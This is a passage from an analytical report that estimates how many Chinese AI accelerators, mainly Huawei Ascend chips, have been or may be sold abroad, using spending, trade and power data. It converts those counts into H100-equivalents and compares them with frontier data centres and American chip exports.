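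The noise is far worse in Malaysia, because the country both uses AI servers and re-exports them. Stan reports that in June 2026 Malaysian customs seized a $13 million shipment of chips bound for re-export. Someone who had only the customs total could mistake a shipment of that value for almost 800 Ascend chips at the 910C's current price. If $2 billion of servers of all kinds passed through the country in a year and the two sides' records differed by 5 per cent, the discrepancy would be $100 million, enough to hide about 6,000 910Cs.

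### Power

Every accelerator needs electricity and cooling, and a data centre can't run more of them than its power supply allows:

Chips = usable power ÷ power per installed accelerator

Usable power is what reaches the computers after cooling and electrical losses. The power per installed accelerator must include its share of the ordinary processors, memory and network. Using a figure for the chip alone, which is easier to find, greatly overestimates the number of chips. Epoch AI says the chips it tracks would draw more than 10 gigawatts before server and data-centre overheads.

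A reasonable assumption for Huawei's large machines is 1.5 kilowatts per installed accelerator, so a full CloudMatrix 384 would draw 576 kilowatts. Assuming cooling and losses add 30 per cent, demand at the meter would be 1.95 kilowatts per accelerator. The true figures will vary with the model, climate and workload.

On these assumptions, the 2,008 chips in the Egyptian bid would need about 3.9 megawatts. A site with a 1-megawatt connection could run only about 500 of them at full load, so a claim that all 2,008 were operating there would be wrong. A 20-megawatt connection, the size of the planned Nvidia centre's first phase, could power about 10,000 chips, but it wouldn't show how many the operator had installed.

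DeepSeek's site in Inner Mongolia illustrates the second point. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek傳採購16萬顆華為昇騰950DT 劍指AI推理算力* reports that the data centre is planned at around a gigawatt, and that the 160,000 950DTs will fill only part of it. At 1.95 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt would power about 513,000 chips, more than three times the number DeepSeek reportedly plans to install. The 160,000 chips would draw about 310 megawatts. The remaining capacity may be for later chips or other hardware, or may not be assigned yet.

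Power is most useful as an upper limit on the estimates based on spending. The middle estimate for Malaysia, 9,000 910Cs, would need about 18 megawatts. If Telekom Malaysia set aside a 5-megawatt hall for the sovereign cloud, at most about 2,600 chips could run there, whatever the budget. That limit would rule out most of the estimates in the table above, and the hall's power capacity would be much easier to check than the government's spending on software.

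### The combined range to December 2026

The indirect evidence gives a size for the Malaysian deal and some limits on what deliveries could have gone unnoticed, but it doesn't reveal any that the press missed. The figures below cover Chinese AI chips sold abroad up to 5 December 2026 and exclude remote use and chips in Huawei's own foreign data centres.

The number of confirmed deliveries with a stated quantity is zero, since Eric Xu gave no figure for Huawei's "limited volumes" abroad.

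Open deals are usually counted by multiplying the size of each by its chance of completion and adding the results. The chances in the table are based on judgement. They refer to completion at any time, so most of these chips would leave China after 2026, if at all.

| Open deal | Chips if completed | Low chance | Middle chance | High chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, sovereign cloud | 9,000 | 5% | 15% | 35% |
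| Egypt | 2,008 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| South Korea, first sales | 500 | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| The offers of 2025, treated as one lot | 3,000 | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Weighted sum, rounded | | 800 | 2,250 | 5,000 |

Malaysia has reasons to choose Huawei. 최 reports that Prime Minister Anwar is uneasy about the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are abroad, and that Telekom Malaysia already works closely with Huawei. But American officials objected to Huawei equipment processing intelligence that foreign governments share with Malaysia. The government was also considering a different kind of tender that would let Nvidia and other American companies take part more directly.

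The American support that Malaysia accepted in November also makes a Huawei purchase less likely. Supply is another obstacle. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C had sold out there by late August, so Huawei would have to take the chips from Chinese customers. Fifteen per cent may therefore be too high.

The estimated chance is higher for Egypt because Huawei has made a specific offer and the order is small enough to fill easily. The American response also looked weak in August. Stan found no confirmation that Nvidia, AMD or Microsoft had agreed to join a rival bid, and an American programme to promote AI exports had produced no deals in more than a year. The Nvidia project announced two weeks later reduces Egypt's need for Huawei, but it doesn't replace the government system in the tender.

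The figure of 500 chips for South Korea, roughly eight Atlas 950 cabinets, is an assumption because nobody has reported an order. The 2025 offers are assigned a low chance of leading to sales because more than a year passed without a known sale. Latin America adds nothing to the total because Huawei has made no known offer there.

Malaysia accounts for 60 per cent of the middle total, although its chip count comes entirely from a budget and a guessed share. Raising Malaysia's chance by ten percentage points adds 900 chips to the total, while the same change for Egypt adds 200. The total depends just as much on Malaysia's chip count. With the middle chances unchanged, a count of 3,600 would lower the total to about 1,400, and a count of 18,100 would raise it to about 3,600.

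The sum of 2,250 chips is an average over possible outcomes, few of which are close to it. If the deals were independent, there would be a 64 per cent chance that neither Malaysia nor Egypt bought anything, and the median outcome would be 500 chips, all bought by South Korea. The deals probably aren't independent, because other governments would hesitate if Washington punished the first one to buy, and might follow if it did nothing. This leaves the average unchanged but makes both very low and very high totals more likely.

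The upper bound for chips already sold abroad is about 20,000. It is also a judgement, made by adding generous allowances for what could have escaped notice:

- 10,000 for Xu's unnamed countries, as if ten of them had received 1,000 chips each.
- 5,000 for other Chinese makers, including chips inside appliances that AI developers sell.
- 3,000 for the offers of 2025, in case one of them led to a sale after all.
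- 1,000 for South Korea.
- 1,000 for Brazil, which according to Stan is building one Chinese and one American AI supercomputer. He doesn't say whose accelerators the Chinese one will use.

The Malaysian cloud and the Egyptian bid add nothing to this estimate, because neither government was known to have chosen Huawei by December. Production doesn't rule out a higher figure, since 20,000 chips are less than 1 per cent of what Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2025 and 2026. Cost and power use make a higher figure less likely. At the 910C's price, 20,000 chips alone would cost about $330 million, and they would draw about 39 megawatts. That might go unnoticed if it were spread over many small sites, but several times as much would probably have shown up in budgets or building plans.

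The number of chips exported to date is most likely in the hundreds or low thousands. Huawei's known offers were of that size, and "limited volumes" would be an odd way to describe many more. A Malaysian decision on Huawei would change the outlook faster than any other news. If Malaysia chose Huawei, the weighted sum would rise from about 2,250 to 9,900, and if it ruled Huawei out, the sum would fall to about 900. Neither decision would change the number of chips already abroad until the first shipment left China.

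## Converting chip counts into computing power

A thousand Ascend 910Cs provide about twice as much computing power as a thousand 910Bs, so a chip count is a poor measure of what the buyer can do with the chips. Analysts usually express each chip as a fraction of an Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. The fraction depends on which property of the chips they compare.

### Peak performance and number formats

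A chip's peak performance is the number of calculations it could complete per second if it never had to wait for data. The usual unit is the TFLOPS, a trillion operations per second, and 1,000 TFLOPS make one PFLOPS. The peak depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. The FP16 format uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip with the right circuits can process more of them at once. The H100 reaches 989 TFLOPS at FP16 and 1,979 at FP8, and it has no FP4 mode.

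American export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the peak speed in TFLOPS by the number of bits. The H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits, because halving the bits doubles the speed. The 910C scores 780 × 16 = 12,480 and the newer Ascend 950 scores 1,000 × 8 = 8,000. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire (2025) of the Council on Foreign Relations noted this drop in Huawei's published plans and suggested that Huawei might be struggling to make advanced chips domestically.

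The conversion to H100-equivalents is a sum over the chip models in an order:

H100-equivalents = Σ (nᵢ × pᵢ ÷ p_H100)

Here nᵢ is the number of chips of model i, pᵢ is the peak performance of one such chip, and p_H100 is the H100's peak performance in the same number format. For example, a hundred 950DTs at FP8 equal 100 × 1,000 ÷ 1,979, or about 51 H100-equivalents.

Both peaks in each fraction must use the same number format. Dividing the 950DT's FP4 peak of 2,000 TFLOPS by the H100's FP8 peak would make the two chips look equal and double the estimate. Nvidia also advertises "sparse" peaks, which assume that the chip can skip half of the multiplications. Tom's Hardware lists the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but better memory, at 4 PFLOPS of FP8, which is a sparse figure. Using it would understate the 950DT's performance as a quarter of an H100's. The figures below are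 dense peaks, which assume that no multiplications are skipped.

The older Ascend chips have no FP8 mode, so Epoch AI instead divides the 910C's FP16 peak by the H100's FP16 peak, which gives 0.79. Each ratio compares two chips in the same format, but a total that includes both generations mixes FP8 and FP16 ratios. Using FP16 for every chip would avoid this.

When only a budget is known, the estimate of computing power depends heavily on which chip model the buyer is assumed to choose. The middle estimate for Malaysia's sovereign cloud was 9,000 910Cs, or about 7,100 H100-equivalents. At September's prices, the same money would buy 4,000 950DTs, or only about 2,000 H100-equivalents.

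### Seven chips compared

| Chip | FP16, TFLOPS | FP8, TFLOPS | FP4, TFLOPS | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Power, watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | about 390 | – | – | 64 | about 1.6 | – |
| Ascend 910C | 780 | – | – | 128 | 3.2 | about 1,440 installed |
| Ascend 950PR | – | 1,000 | 2,000 (card: 1,560) | 128 (card: 112) | 1.6 (card: 1.4) | 600 for the card |
| Ascend 950DT | (server: 425) | 1,000 (server: 804) | 2,000 (server: 1,560) | 144 (server: 96) | 4.0 | up to 1,810 installed |
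| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 2,500 | about 5,000 | 13,500 | 279 | 8.0 | up to 1,400 |
| Nvidia Rubin | – | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 19.2 to 22 | – |

A dash means the chip lacks the format or there is no firm figure. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its own memory. As before, "installed" power includes the chip's share of the rest of the machine.

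The first figures for the 950 series are the peaks that Xu announced in September 2025, and those in brackets are for products on sale. Huawei's specifications for the Atlas 650E, a server with eight 950DTs, give 6.43 PFLOPS of FP8. That is 804 TFLOPS per chip, about a fifth less than announced. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) gives 1.56 PFLOPS of FP4 for the Atlas 350 card, which has one 950PR, and this is below the announced peak by a similar proportion.

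Manufacturing probably explains the shortfall. Shan and Patel, who tested a 950PR, report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that the 950 comes in many versions, with different numbers of processor cores and amounts of memory. They explain that only some of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, so Huawei sells the weaker ones in lesser versions. The 950DT therefore has no single peak speed, and neither does the 910B, which comes in at least four versions. The table's speed and bandwidth for the 910B are half of the 910C's, which Tom's Hardware lists as 780 TFLOPS and 3.2 TB/s in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

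### How the measure changes the ranking

The 950DT equals half an H100 in announced FP8 performance, but its memory bandwidth is slightly higher, at 4.0 TB/s compared with 3.35 TB/s.

Whether peak performance or memory speed matters more depends on the work. Training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so peak performance is the better guide. Running a model has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which is also mostly arithmetic. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and has to read much of the model from memory for each token. A chip with fast memory can do well at decode even if its arithmetic is slow.

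The H100-equivalent does not account for memory speed. The 950PR and 950DT each count as 0.51 because they have the same peak computing speed, but the 950PR reads its memory at only 40 per cent of the 950DT's speed, so it would run a chatbot noticeably more slowly.

Even the ranking of Huawei's own chips depends on the measure. The 950DT has more memory bandwidth than the 910C and supports FP8 and FP4, which the 910C does not. But at FP16, the 950DT in the Atlas 650E reaches little more than half the 910C's speed. A laboratory with older software that needs FP16 might prefer the 910C.

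The 950DT has half the B300's memory bandwidth, a fifth of its FP8 performance and about a seventh of its FP4 performance. The gap is wider at FP4 because the B300 is nearly three times as fast at FP4 as at FP8, while the 950DT is only twice as fast.

The comparison also depends on price. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the two chips offer equal bandwidth per dollar, and the B300 offers 3.4 times the FP4 performance per dollar. In September 2026, however, Huawei was quoting about $37,300 for a 950DT. At that price, the B300 would offer almost twice the bandwidth per dollar and more than six times the FP4 performance per dollar.

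### What the peak leaves out

No chip runs at its peak for long. Engineers measure the shortfall in training as model FLOPs utilization, the share of the peak that goes into the model's own calculations. Some time is also lost to breakdowns and restarts. The work a cluster really does is therefore:

Useful performance = chips × peak × utilization × share of time making progress

A cluster of 1,000 chips that runs at 30 per cent utilization and makes progress 60 per cent of the time does the work of 180 chips running at full capacity without interruption. Nvidia clusters also lose performance in these ways, so H100-equivalents are misleading only to the extent that Huawei's losses are larger.

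Huawei's chips probably deliver less of their rated computing power than Nvidia's, and software is one reason. Huawei's programming system, CANN, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Software can also change how much the same hardware produces. In one test of an Nvidia rack that Epoch AI cites, changing the program that served the model raised output per chip from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second.

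The network is harder to judge. A large supernode helps when a model is too big for a few chips, and it lets Huawei make up for weak chips by joining more of them. Huawei advertises 2 TB/s of network bandwidth for each 950, which Epoch AI takes to mean 1 TB/s in each direction, slightly more than the 0.9 TB/s in Nvidia's Blackwell racks. But Nvidia's figure holds between any two chips in a 72-chip rack, even when all of them are sending data. Huawei's figure is the rate at which a chip can send data into a shared network. In the largest machines, data for a distant chip may have to queue, and Huawei doesn't publish measurements of the delay.

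Using more chips also takes more electricity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* compared Huawei's 384-chip machine with Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack. Huawei's machine had almost twice the FP16-class performance but used 4.1 times as much power, or about 2.5 times as much energy per calculation.

### Huawei's own tests

Huawei's best-known training result is for Pangu Ultra, a language model that it trained on roughly 6,000 Ascend processors. Huawei reported a utilization of about 30 per cent after tuning, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). Huawei has also said that it cut daily training failures by 70 per cent and raised utilization by half. Neither claim comes with a baseline, so the resulting failure rate and utilization can't be calculated.

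Huawei's engineers also tested a CloudMatrix 384 running DeepSeek-R1, with the model's numbers stored as 8-bit integers. Each 910C processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second and generated 1,943 tokens per second with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token. When the limit was 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second. The engineers calculated that they got more tokens from each unit of peak performance than published tests of Nvidia's H100 and H800 did. This suggests that careful tuning can make good use of a 910C, but the engineers had tuned their own system and were comparing it with results that others obtained under different conditions.

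Huawei's advertising figures are less reliable. Huawei claims that the Atlas 350 is 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20, based on the Atlas 350's FP4 performance. The H20 has no FP4 mode, so Huawei must be comparing the chips' speeds in different number formats.

In his 2025 speech, Xu projected that an Atlas 950 SuperPoD with 8,192 950DT chips would train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip machine, which uses 910Cs. It would have 21 times as many chips, which implies that each 950DT would do about a fifth less training work than a 910C. For inference, he projected a 26.5-fold gain, or about a quarter more work per chip.

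### Tests by customers and outsiders

In an early outside assessment, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed about 60 per cent as well as an H100, McGuire reports. Based on its specifications, it should reach 79 per cent, so it fell about a quarter short of its expected performance.

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published better evidence from its live service, collected during that afternoon's busiest period. It compared 950DTs with an unnamed competing chip, with both running its V4.1 Flash model on prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* reports that people in the industry believe the competitor is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, from the generation before the B300.

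| Measure | 950DT | Competitor | 950DT as share of competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% longer |
| Output speed for one user | 138 tokens/s | 239 tokens/s | 58% |
| Revenue per chip per hour, at off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan | 37% |

Revenue is the most useful row for converting chip counts, because it reflects all the work a chip does for all its users. The revenue figure of 37 per cent lies between the 950DT's share of the competitor's FP8 performance, about 20 per cent, and the chip's share of the competitor's memory bandwidth, 50 per cent. For this kind of work, using peak performance would therefore underestimate the 950DT, and using bandwidth would overestimate it. The revenue figure doesn't show which chip is the better investment, because DeepSeek left out the cost of the chips, electricity and maintenance, as Lianhe Zaobao's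 *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* points out.

TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* gives separate speeds for the two stages. In prefill, the 950DT processed 26,030 tokens per second, about a third of the competitor's 77,740. In decode, its speed rose from 2,469 tokens per second to about 6,800 after DeepSeek rewrote its software and spread the model over groups of 64 chips instead of 32. An estimate of the chip's worth made before those changes would have been too low by a factor of 2.75 for decode, although the chip's peak was the same.

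These results come from a customer's real traffic, so they are more persuasive than a seller's demonstration. But DeepSeek isn't a neutral tester, because it depends on Huawei for chips. It also has some of the best engineers in the field for making slow hardware fast. And 97 per cent of the input was text the system had already processed and stored, so it could skip most of the prefill work. A ministry with ordinary staff and more varied questions should expect lower performance.

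Outside evidence on training is more limited. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators without having to go back to an earlier saved state. Meituan didn't name the chips, but it said they had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, so Cunningham thinks they were probably 910Bs or something similar. He estimates that the final run took about 33 days, assuming Huawei's own figure of 30 per cent utilization because Meituan published neither its utilization nor its failure rate. LongCat is therefore good evidence that very large training runs on Chinese chips are possible, but it doesn't establish how efficient they are.

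There is no published training result for the 950DT. In September 2026 Huawei said only that tests had produced "good results" and that it expected Chinese developers to begin training on the chip in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

Cunningham's model estimates that one Nvidia GB300, which contains the B300, is equivalent to about three 950DTs for inference and eight to ten for training. The inference ratio fits DeepSeek's later data reasonably well (318 yuan is 2.7 times 118), although those data are for a slightly older Nvidia chip. Nobody has tested the training ratio, which is well above the fivefold gap in peak FP8 performance because Cunningham assumes that Huawei's chips lose more performance to communication, failures and restarts.

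### The Egyptian bid

If the 600 inference chips in Huawei's bid are 950s, like the 1,408 for training, the announced FP8 peak gives:

2,008 × 1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1,015 H100-equivalents

If the 600 are 910Bs, their FP16 peak has to stand in for the missing FP8 one:

(1,408 × 1,000 ÷ 1,979) + (600 × 390 ÷ 989) ≈ 711 + 237 = 948 H100-equivalents

The table repeats the calculation with other measures.

| Measure | All 950s | 1,408 950s and 600 910Bs |
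|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, announced FP8 peak | 1,015 | 948 |
| H100-equivalents, FP8 peak of the Atlas 650E | 816 | 808 |
| H100-equivalents, FP16 for every chip | 863 | 842 |
| H100s with the same total memory bandwidth, if the 950s are 950DTs | 2,398 | 1,968 |
| B300s with the same FP4 peak | 297 | Not possible, as the 910B has no FP4 |

In the mixed cases, the 910Bs are always counted at their FP16 performance. The bid is worth between 800 and 1,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which version of the 950 Huawei delivers, and about 900 is a sensible round figure. The choice between 950s and 910Bs changes the total by at most 7 per cent, which is less than the gap between the peak performance Huawei announced and the peak listed in its server specifications. The choice would matter more to people using the inference clusters, because a 910B has less than half the memory bandwidth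 of a 950DT.

At FP4, the same 2,008 chips equal only about 300 B300s, which agrees with Stan's comparison to "a few hundred top Nvidia processors". This figure and the 1,015 H100-equivalents are both correct, but they use different reference chips and number formats. At FP8, a B300 has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so 1,015 H100-equivalents become about 400 B300s. Switching to FP4 lowers the number to about 300 because the B300 gains more from the shorter format than the 950 does. The H100 figure suits a comparison between the bid and an older H100 cluster, while the B300 figure suits a comparison with what Egypt could buy from Nvidia instead, provided that Egypt's software can use FP4.

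Neither answer describes a single machine, since the largest training job could use only the 1,408 training chips, or about 710 H100-equivalents. Those chips would match only 140 to 180 GB300s at Cunningham's training ratio. If the 600 inference chips are 950DTs, they would match about 200 GB300s at his three-to-one inference ratio. That would require Egypt's engineers to tune them about as well as DeepSeek does.

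## Comparison with frontier clusters and American chip sales

Huawei's bid in Egypt covers about 900 H100-equivalents, while the largest AI data centre in the world has about 1,475,000. A fair comparison matches one site with another, a year's exports with a year's sales, or the total installed on each side by the same date.

Mixing these quantities produces correct but misleading numbers. If Huawei sold 1,000 chips to each of 100 foreign governments, the total would be close to the about 112,000 chips at its own data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. But the 100 buyers could not train one large model together, because chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. Comparing a single year's exports with the world's accumulated stock is also misleading. A company that exports 2,000 chips a year has 20,000 abroad after ten years, so counting only one year's exports would make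 its presence look a tenth of its real size.

### One site with one site

Figures for the largest sites go out of date within weeks. In September 2026, Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power, the capacity available to its computers, excluding cooling. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed it at 946 megawatts, behind a site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 1,246 megawatts, which made Colossus 2 the largest by both power and computing capacity.

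| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power, MW | Known chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | – |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 | 302,400 B300s, plus others |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 | – |
| Bayin Ulanqab (VNET) | 123,000 | 221 | about 156,000 910Cs, calculated |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 81,000 | 170 | 104,700 910Cs and 7,700 910Bs |
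| DeepSeek's planned installation | 81,000 | about 240, calculated | 160,000 950DTs |
| Huawei's Egyptian bid | about 900 | about 3, calculated | 2,008 Ascends |

The chip counts for Abilene and Horinger come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). The calculated power figures are based on an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per installed accelerator.

The Egyptian bid's training cloud, at about 710 H100-equivalents, is the fairest comparison with a single frontier site. Colossus 2 is roughly 2,100 times as large. Epoch AI normally tracks only data centres that will reach about 100 megawatts, though its threshold is lower outside the United States. At 3 megawatts, the Egyptian system would still be far too small to include.

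The largest known sites using Ascend chips are in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and will reach 141,000 in early 2028. That is 5.5 per cent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI gave the share as 7 per cent in early November, before it raised its estimate for the American site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger Chinese campus, possibly used by ByteDance, with 123,000 H100-equivalents. If all of that comes from 910Cs, the campus holds about a quarter of the 910Cs that Huawei had made by the end of 2025. This is possible, but it is a large share for one customer, and the customer's identity is a guess.

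Power is a poor measure of computing capacity in these comparisons. Horinger has 14 per cent of Colossus 2's IT power but less than 6 per cent of its computing capacity, because Ascend chips do less computing per watt. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity.

The estimates rely on satellite images of cooling equipment, permits and company statements. Epoch AI says that about 80 per cent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Chip types in China are harder to establish. On 1 November Epoch AI estimated that another Huawei site, in Wuhu, had 97,000 H100-equivalents. Five days later it cut that to 53,000, after replacing most of the 910Cs in its estimate with a mixture of chips that included 83,600 of Nvidia's much weaker H20s. An error of that size would change the ranking of the Chinese sites but barely affect the gap between them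 and the American ones.

DeepSeek's planned installation would be about 80 times as large as the Egyptian bid (160,000 ÷ 2,008 ≈ 79.7). The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says that the Ulanqab site could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, and that DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. The company is reportedly developing its own inference chip, which could reduce the order.

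According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek wants the chips for inference and currently has no plans to train on them. Measuring the site in H100-equivalents therefore understates its value. By that measure, its 160,000 chips would equal the 112,400 at Horinger, but they would have almost twice the total memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating answers.

The largest AI sites will have grown by the time DeepSeek's site opens. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the largest site would have more than 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would provide about 1.5 per cent as much computing power. The pace may not last, but newer chips make it easier to sustain. At FP8, about 9,100 of Nvidia's Rubin chips would match all 160,000 of DeepSeek's.

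The computing available for one training run can be less or more than a single data centre's capacity. A large data centre can serve many users, and a company can link several sites for one run, although Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes this as less efficient. The owner of Colossus 2 could devote all of the site's 1,475,000 H100-equivalents to one job, but may rarely do so.

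### A year's exports with a year's sales

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's that of 23 million. Nvidia would produce about four times as many chips but 26 times as much computing power, because its average chip has the computing power of 3.9 H100s and Huawei's has that of 0.59.

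Huawei's total follows from its production mix. The 1,070,000 chips of the 950 series count as 0.505 each and the 430,000 910Cs as 0.789:

(1,070,000 × 0.505) + (430,000 × 0.789) ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents

Dividing annual output by the 8,760 hours in a year shows how small the Egyptian bid is for each company:

- Huawei, in chips: 1,500,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 171 an hour, and 2,008 ÷ 171 ≈ 12 hours.
- Huawei, in computing power: 880,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 100 H100-equivalents an hour, and 900 ÷ 100 = 9 hours.
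- Nvidia, in computing power: 23,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 2,626 H100-equivalents an hour, and 900 ÷ 2,626 ≈ 0.34 hours, or about 21 minutes.

At the higher value of 1,015 H100-equivalents, the bid would equal 23 minutes of Nvidia's output. The Huawei figure comparable to Nvidia's 21 minutes is 9 hours. Using Huawei's 12-hour figure would exaggerate the gap between the companies because it is based on a count of chips, not H100-equivalents.

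Epoch AI's central estimate puts Huawei's computing output just below 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and even at the extremes of the confidence intervals the figure reaches only 6 per cent. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth. Its whole 2026 output would have the bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s, or between 5 and 6 per cent of what Epoch AI's figures imply for Nvidia.

These ratios understate American supply because they count only Nvidia. Broadcom, which builds Google's TPU accelerators, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). At that rate, Broadcom ships as much computing power every 40 days as Huawei produces in a year.

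### Installed totals

The number of Chinese chips in use abroad should be compared with other totals of chips accumulated over time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated earlier in 2026 that Chinese users had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90 per cent range: 1.8 to 4.8 million), out of about 20 million worldwide.

| Source of China's computing | H100-equivalents |
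|---|---|
| Foreign data centres used remotely | 1,026,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | about 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | about 452,000 |

The upper bound for Chinese chips sold abroad is about 20,000. If they were all 910Cs, they would provide about 15,800 H100-equivalents, or 1.7 per cent of the total for Chinese-made chips and less than 0.1 per cent of the world total. The number sold is more likely in the hundreds or low thousands, which would make these shares at least several times smaller.

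The largest and least certain entry in the table is Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, which ChinaTalk puts at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Most of this use is in Southeast Asia, and much of it is on leading American chips. Even the low end of the range is 38 times the upper bound for Chinese chips sold abroad. Chinese companies have therefore used American chips outside China far more than foreigners have used Chinese chips.

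The world total is growing so quickly that China's share can be badly wrong if the two figures come from different dates. Epoch AI counted just over 15 million H100-equivalents sold by January 2026, and it expects Nvidia to add another 23 million during the year. Dividing a December 2026 estimate of Chinese exports by January's world total would give more than twice the true share. These totals count chips sold, so they include some that have since failed or don't yet have a data center to house them.

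### American chips for the Gulf and Southeast Asia

Huawei's foreign offers are most directly comparable to what American companies supply to the same regions. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025, two months before Huawei's approaches to the Gulf were reported, the United States and the United Arab Emirates were negotiating a deal for 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. If these were B300s, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, one year's supply would be equivalent to about 1.26 million H100s, more than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

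Only a fifth of those chips were for G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. American companies would install the rest in their own data centres in the UAE. Chips that Huawei installs in its own data centres abroad should be counted separately from its sales, so a fair comparison also excludes the American companies' chips. G42's share would be 100,000 chips a year, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei was offering the 910B in the "low thousands", and 3,000 of those would be equivalent to roughly 1,000 to 1,200 H100s.

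The UAE figure was a proposal, and the approvals that followed in November 2025 were much smaller. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military* quotes a congressman's letter that describes tens of thousands of chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, worth an estimated US$1 billion. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 for a B300, US$1 billion would buy 25,000 chips, or about 63,000 H100-equivalents. This is still 70 times the Egyptian bid, although the letter covers export approvals, not deliveries.

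There is no comparable total for Southeast Asia, where chips are often owned by a company from one country, used by a company from another and located in a third. Two data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor are large enough to be on Epoch AI's list. ChinaTalk calls a cluster in Johor that the American company Oracle operates for ByteDance the biggest uncertainty in its estimate of remote use. Counting such a cluster as American chips sold to Malaysia would accurately record the shipment, but it would be a poor measure of how much computing Malaysians have.

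The American rules of November 2026 may reduce this trade. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease B300s in Indonesia and suspended talks on other deals. The chips were due to become available in 2027, so the cancellation does not reduce the installed total for 2026.

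### The 879,000 approvals for China

American chips also go to China itself, though far fewer have been delivered than approved. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that the Commerce Department had approved shipments of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The companies had asked for 3.4 million, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Tencent received approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, together 31 per cent of the approved total.

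The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and a similar AMD chip, the MI325X. Counting each chip as one H100-equivalent gives a total of 879,000. Full delivery would therefore have given Chinese companies almost exactly as much computing power as all the Ascend chips Huawei will produce in 2026.

That did not happen. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* describes what followed. By May 2026 about ten companies had clearance to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since said that it no longer ships H200s to China. No public source gives the number delivered, but these statements are consistent with anything from a few hundred to some tens of thousands.

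No H200s had arrived in China by May, so nearly all of the 678,000 Nvidia accelerators that IDC counted there in the first half of 2026 must have been other products. Adding the approved H200s to IDC's count would overstate the total by hundreds of thousands of chips.

The number of chips requested is some evidence of demand. Chinese companies asked for 3.4 million H200s in six months. McGuire argued for the Council on Foreign Relations that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The companies would probably have bought fewer than they requested, since some may have inflated their requests because they expected Washington to cut them.

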